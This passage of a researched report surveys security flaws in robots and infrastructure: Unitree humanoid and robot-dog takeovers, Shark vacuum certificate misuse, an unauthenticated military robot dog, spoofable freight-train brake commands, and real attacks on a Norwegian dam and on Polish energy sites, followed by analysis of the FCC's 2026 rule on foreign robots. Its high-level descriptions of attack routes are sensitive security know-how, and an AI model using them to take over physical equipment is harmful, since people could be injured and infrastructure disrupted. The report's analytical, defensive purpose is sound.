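Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 humanoid and published the results on 27 August 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that the robot answered setup requests from Bluetooth devices that had not paired with it. Its answer included an encrypted secret key that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. The service decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, whether or not they owned the robot. Sending the encrypted key would have been safe if the service had checked who was asking to decrypt it. A memory error in the robot's Bluetooth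 program then let Laflamme take over the computer that controls its movement.

Laflamme points out that an attacker could turn off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. For comparison, Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second has as much energy as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The attack could also spread from one G1 to another, but Laflamme tested this only on two robots in one room.

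Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July, which stopped the attack as Laflamme had carried it out. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) says that when he published, nobody had confirmed that any version of the robot's firmware fixed the flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

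In its record *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classes the Bluetooth flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. Under the NCSC's test, this kind of flaw is forgivable.

### Vacuum cleaners and a military robot dog

Each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate to authenticate itself to Amazon's cloud service, but the certificates carried far too many permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums, took the certificate from one and used it to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could see the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. A standard defence was available, because Amazon's service lets a manufacturer restrict each certificate to its own device.

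In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one of Amazon's regions, and about 674,000 of those machines replied in a way associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. rightly warns that this does not mean anyone hacked 674,000 vacuums. SharkNinja fixed the permissions in its cloud service by 20 July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces, had a more elementary flaw. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, and then watch through the cameras, steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop. Two related flaws let an intruder join the operator's session unnoticed, or cut the operator off and keep control. INCIBE's advisory lists no fix.

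### The brakes on American freight trains

The last car of an American freight train carries a device that can apply the brakes when the driver sends a radio command from the locomotive. Only a checksum protects the command, so anyone who has suitable radio equipment and knows the format can send a valid brake command. A sudden stop can disrupt a railway line and may endanger the train.

Neil Smith, a security researcher, reported the flaw to the US government in 2012. The Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, regarded the danger as largely theoretical. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on the flaw, now designated CVE-2025-1727, in July 2025. The association planned to begin replacing the equipment in 2026. Roughly 75,000 devices need to be replaced or upgraded.

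The agency knew of no attack that used this flaw. But in August 2023, saboteurs in Poland stopped about 20 trains by broadcasting a stop signal on a railway radio system that also lacked authentication.

### Two attacks on working plant

In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. For about four hours it released nearly 500 litres a second more than the required minimum. The river could carry much more than that, and nobody was hurt. The dam's operators suspected that a weak password had let the hackers into an internet-connected control panel. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

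The attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025 was larger, hitting about 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant and a factory. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that the attackers had entered the farms through network devices that were exposed to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity at login. Some of the control equipment still had its default passwords. The attackers damaged the equipment's software so that the grid operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, although the farms kept producing electricity.

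Neither attack required a clever way to bypass a good defence. In the Polish case, the attackers did considerable damage to the equipment once inside, but changing a password or requiring a second login check would have blocked some of the routes they used.

| Case | Missing check | Standard defence at the time | Manufacturer or industry told | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, several Unitree robots | Who is sending setup commands, and what they contain | A different key for each robot; input checks | From May 2025 | None by 20 September 2025 |
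| Unitree Go2 | Who sent a message or wrote a program | DDS-Security; signed programs | October 2025 | February 2026, but probably not for the EDU edition |
| Unitree G1 | Whether the account owns the robot; limits on memory use | Pairing; ownership check; memory-safe code | About May 2026 | Cloud service in July 2026; firmware reportedly in September |
| Shark vacuums | Which machine a certificate may command | Permissions for one device only | Date unknown | July 2026 |
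| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Who is using the administration page | Login | Date unknown | None reported |
| US end-of-train link | Who sent the brake command | Message authentication | 2012 | Replacement planned from 2026 |
| Norwegian dam (real attack) | Strong proof of identity at login | Strong password; no direct internet access | Does not apply | Operators closed the valve |
| Polish energy sites (real attack) | Second proof of identity; unique passwords | Both | Does not apply | Owners had to repair or replace equipment |

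### How many of these failures were avoidable

All eight were avoidable. The manufacturers could have protected the robots and vacuums, and the owners could have protected the dam and the farms, although equipment makers share the blame for default passwords. The train link is less clear because its designers worked in the 1980s with very limited radio equipment, but by 2012 the railway industry knew about the flaw and could have started on a replacement.

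Eight out of eight is weak evidence of how many attacks on robots are avoidable in general. Researchers who try to break into a robot and fail usually publish nothing. Catalogues such as CVE record flaws in products, so they seldom include the attacks that are hardest to prevent, such as jammed radio links and misleading road signs. Skilled attackers who use unknown flaws may leave no trace, and owners often don't disclose the attacks they notice.

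Price also affects which robots appear in the table. Laflamme and his colleague could share the cost of a Go2, which sells for a few thousand dollars, but few independent researchers can buy a surgical robot. Unitree appears three times partly because its robots are cheap and popular. Even so, only about 15 of the 130 sources in Sabouri's survey include experiments on four-legged robots.

The cases are better evidence about what manufacturers leave out. Sabouri rates the technological readiness of defences from 1 to 9. Protections for a robot's communications score 7 to 9, meaning they are already in use in the field or close to it, while most defences for its perception score only 3 to 5. Seven of the eight cases involved weaknesses in commands, logins or permissions that ready-made defences cover, and the eighth, the G1, combined such a weakness with a memory error.

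### Counts of exposed and vulnerable robots

Larger counts avoid some of the problems of hand-picked cases. In 2022 the security companies Trend Micro and Alias Robotics, with other partners, reported a scan that found more than 600 DDS services, in 34 countries, that anyone on the internet could reach. DDS should normally stay inside a private network, so each exposure was probably a mistake. But a reachable service is not necessarily vulnerable, and industries other than robotics also use DDS. The scan also could not detect a robot like the Go2, whose unprotected messages were open only to machines on the same local network.

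Alias Robotics also runs the Robot Vulnerability Database, which it set up partly to press manufacturers to fix flaws sooner. Its paper *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* reports an early count of more than 280 flaws, which includes both vulnerabilities that an attacker can use and weaknesses that may be harmless.

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a larger database. It collects publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, so it shares the bias towards products that researchers have chosen to examine. The security company VicOne helped to build it, and VicOne's researchers organise the group's hacking events, according to CTFtime. The first analysis used data up to 16 November:

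| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: attack possible over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

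Most of the records behind the 79% figure concern drones or AI software, although it has been taken to describe robots. The 65% figure is more useful, because a login is one of the easiest defences to add. However, it is a share of known flaws, so it does not account for robots with no published flaws.

About half of the robot records have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of this gap may come from record-keeping. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair, whereas a robot maker may fix a flaw without announcing it. The group itself judged that 81 flaws could affect physical safety, which does not mean that anyone has carried out such attacks.

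### Why manufacturers and owners leave defences out

Some products, such as ROS 2, ship with their security features switched off, and a developer who is trying to make a robot walk has little reason to set them up first. Openness can also be a selling point. Customers buy the EDU edition of Unitree's Go2 so that their own programs can command it, which seems to be why Unitree does not plan to close its message system. Unitree could still require each customer to pair a computer with the robot before using the robot.

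Cost affects whether manufacturers use available defences, though the cost of computing rarely does. Manufacturers need staff to design and test the checks and to answer reports. Laflamme admired the work of Unitree's security team but thought the team was badly overstretched. Finding the flaws can be cheap by comparison. Accounts of what Unitree paid him for the G1 research range from $5,000 to $6,700, at most about a third of the price of one $20,000 robot. But buyers can compare robots on price and not on whether an ownership check is missing, so a manufacturer that spends more on security may lose sales.

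Old decisions are expensive to reverse when equipment stays in service for a long time. The American railways cannot update only the device on the last car, because the equipment in the locomotive has to decode the same messages. Railways also run each other's locomotives and cars, so many companies have to switch together or keep the old, unprotected link working in the meantime.

The railways would also need a way to share keys, since one company's locomotive may have to command another company's device. Unitree avoided this kind of work by giving many robots the same key. Shark did the harder part by issuing a certificate to every vacuum, but lost most of the benefit by letting each certificate be used to command other machines.

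Finally, a manufacturer cannot fix a flaw if it ignores the people who report it. The UniPwn researchers spent four months looking for someone at Unitree who would deal with them. A few weeks after they published, the company answered Laflamme within a day. Publication seems to have prompted Unitree to respond after private warnings failed, but it also revealed to attackers flaws that owners could not yet repair.

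How long a repair took depended heavily on where the missing check had to be added. Unitree and SharkNinja could add one to a cloud service and protect every customer at once. Firmware fixes took longer, and each owner has to install them. The train link needs new equipment at both ends. Leaving authentication out of a radio protocol or a chip is therefore a far more lasting mistake than leaving it off a server.

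### The US action on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone may import or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that the law required the addition because a group of government agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC a formal finding of unacceptable risk the day before.

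The measure applies only to new models of foreign robots, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Shops may keep selling models that the FCC has already approved, owners may keep using them, and federal government purchases are unaffected. The list covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, have sensors and a network connection, and operate at a distance from a person. That includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers, but not surgical robots or fixed factory arms, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

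According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot does not count as foreign, and so stays off the list, if its manufacturer makes it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component costs. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Otherwise the manufacturer needs a Conditional Approval from the Department of War and has to apply by 1 January 2028.

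In its finding, the government warns that hostile parties could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates reports that the government cites three incidents: UniPwn; a flaw discovered in early 2026 that opened the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots; and an April 2025 report of a possible built-in backdoor in a robot dog. According to Manufacturing Dive, an apparent backdoor was reported that year in Unitree's Go1.

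The government's best argument for blocking foreign robots is the risk of a backdoor. Authentication keeps strangers out, but it doesn't protect against a manufacturer that holds the keys and writes the updates, or against a state that can give that manufacturer orders. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*, adds that taking one robot apart doesn't show an inspector whether someone has altered a chip in the next.

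The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) argues that acting now is much cheaper than replacing millions of robots later, and that keeping the robots' data in the United States would not stop anyone from taking control of them. The think tank also wants the rule to create a market for American manufacturers. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects praise for the rule from two of those manufacturers, Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots, which both stand to gain from weaker competition.

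Critics in the security industry object that the rule tests the wrong thing. Matt Wyckhouse of Finite State told IMPO that "security is a property of engineering, not geography". The cases support him, since the robot dog with the open administration page comes from a company in Philadelphia, SharkNinja is based in Massachusetts, and American railways maintain the unprotected brake link. UniPwn and the flaw in the household robots gave access to outsiders, and making the robots in the United States would not have added the missing checks.

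The rule does not fit the backdoor argument well. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, it can cover an American company that manufactures abroad and leave out a foreign-owned company that manufactures in America. The 65% test also doesn't take into account who wrote the software. The Department of War will ask about that when a company applies for approval, and about its plans for hiring, investment and factory space. K&L Gates concludes that the process looks more like a commitment to manufacture in America than a technical security audit.

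The rule also has drawbacks for allies and researchers. Erik Nieves of Plus One Robotics complained to Manufacturing Dive that it treats Japan, Germany and South Korea like China. China retaliated with tighter controls on drone exports and sanctions on American companies. *FCC's ban on imports of Chinese advanced robots, power inverters* (Chi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who call national security a pretext. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, warns that American start-ups and researchers may lose access to cheap new Chinese robots before anyone in the West offers an equivalent.

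That last worry may be exaggerated for now, since an organisation can still import up to 4,000 units of a model for testing and development, though the FCC has proposed cutting this to 40. Koetsier's *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* cites one estimate that prices could triple and another that American sales of humanoids could be 41% lower by 2027. These forecasts are uncertain because nobody can yet know how many companies will get approval.

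The robots already in use are a more immediate problem. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock pointed out to IMPO that they have the same firmware and remote access as the models the FCC now blocks. The G1 can stay on sale, although a month after the FCC acted, Laflamme published an attack that took control of it. FCC rules forbid changes to listed equipment, so the new listing would also have stopped manufacturers from sending security patches to foreign robots that the FCC had already approved. The FCC waived that prohibition on the same day for software and firmware updates that protect consumers. According to Sidley, the waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029 and does not cover hardware changes, so a manufacturer would need separate permission to replace an insecure chip in an existing model.
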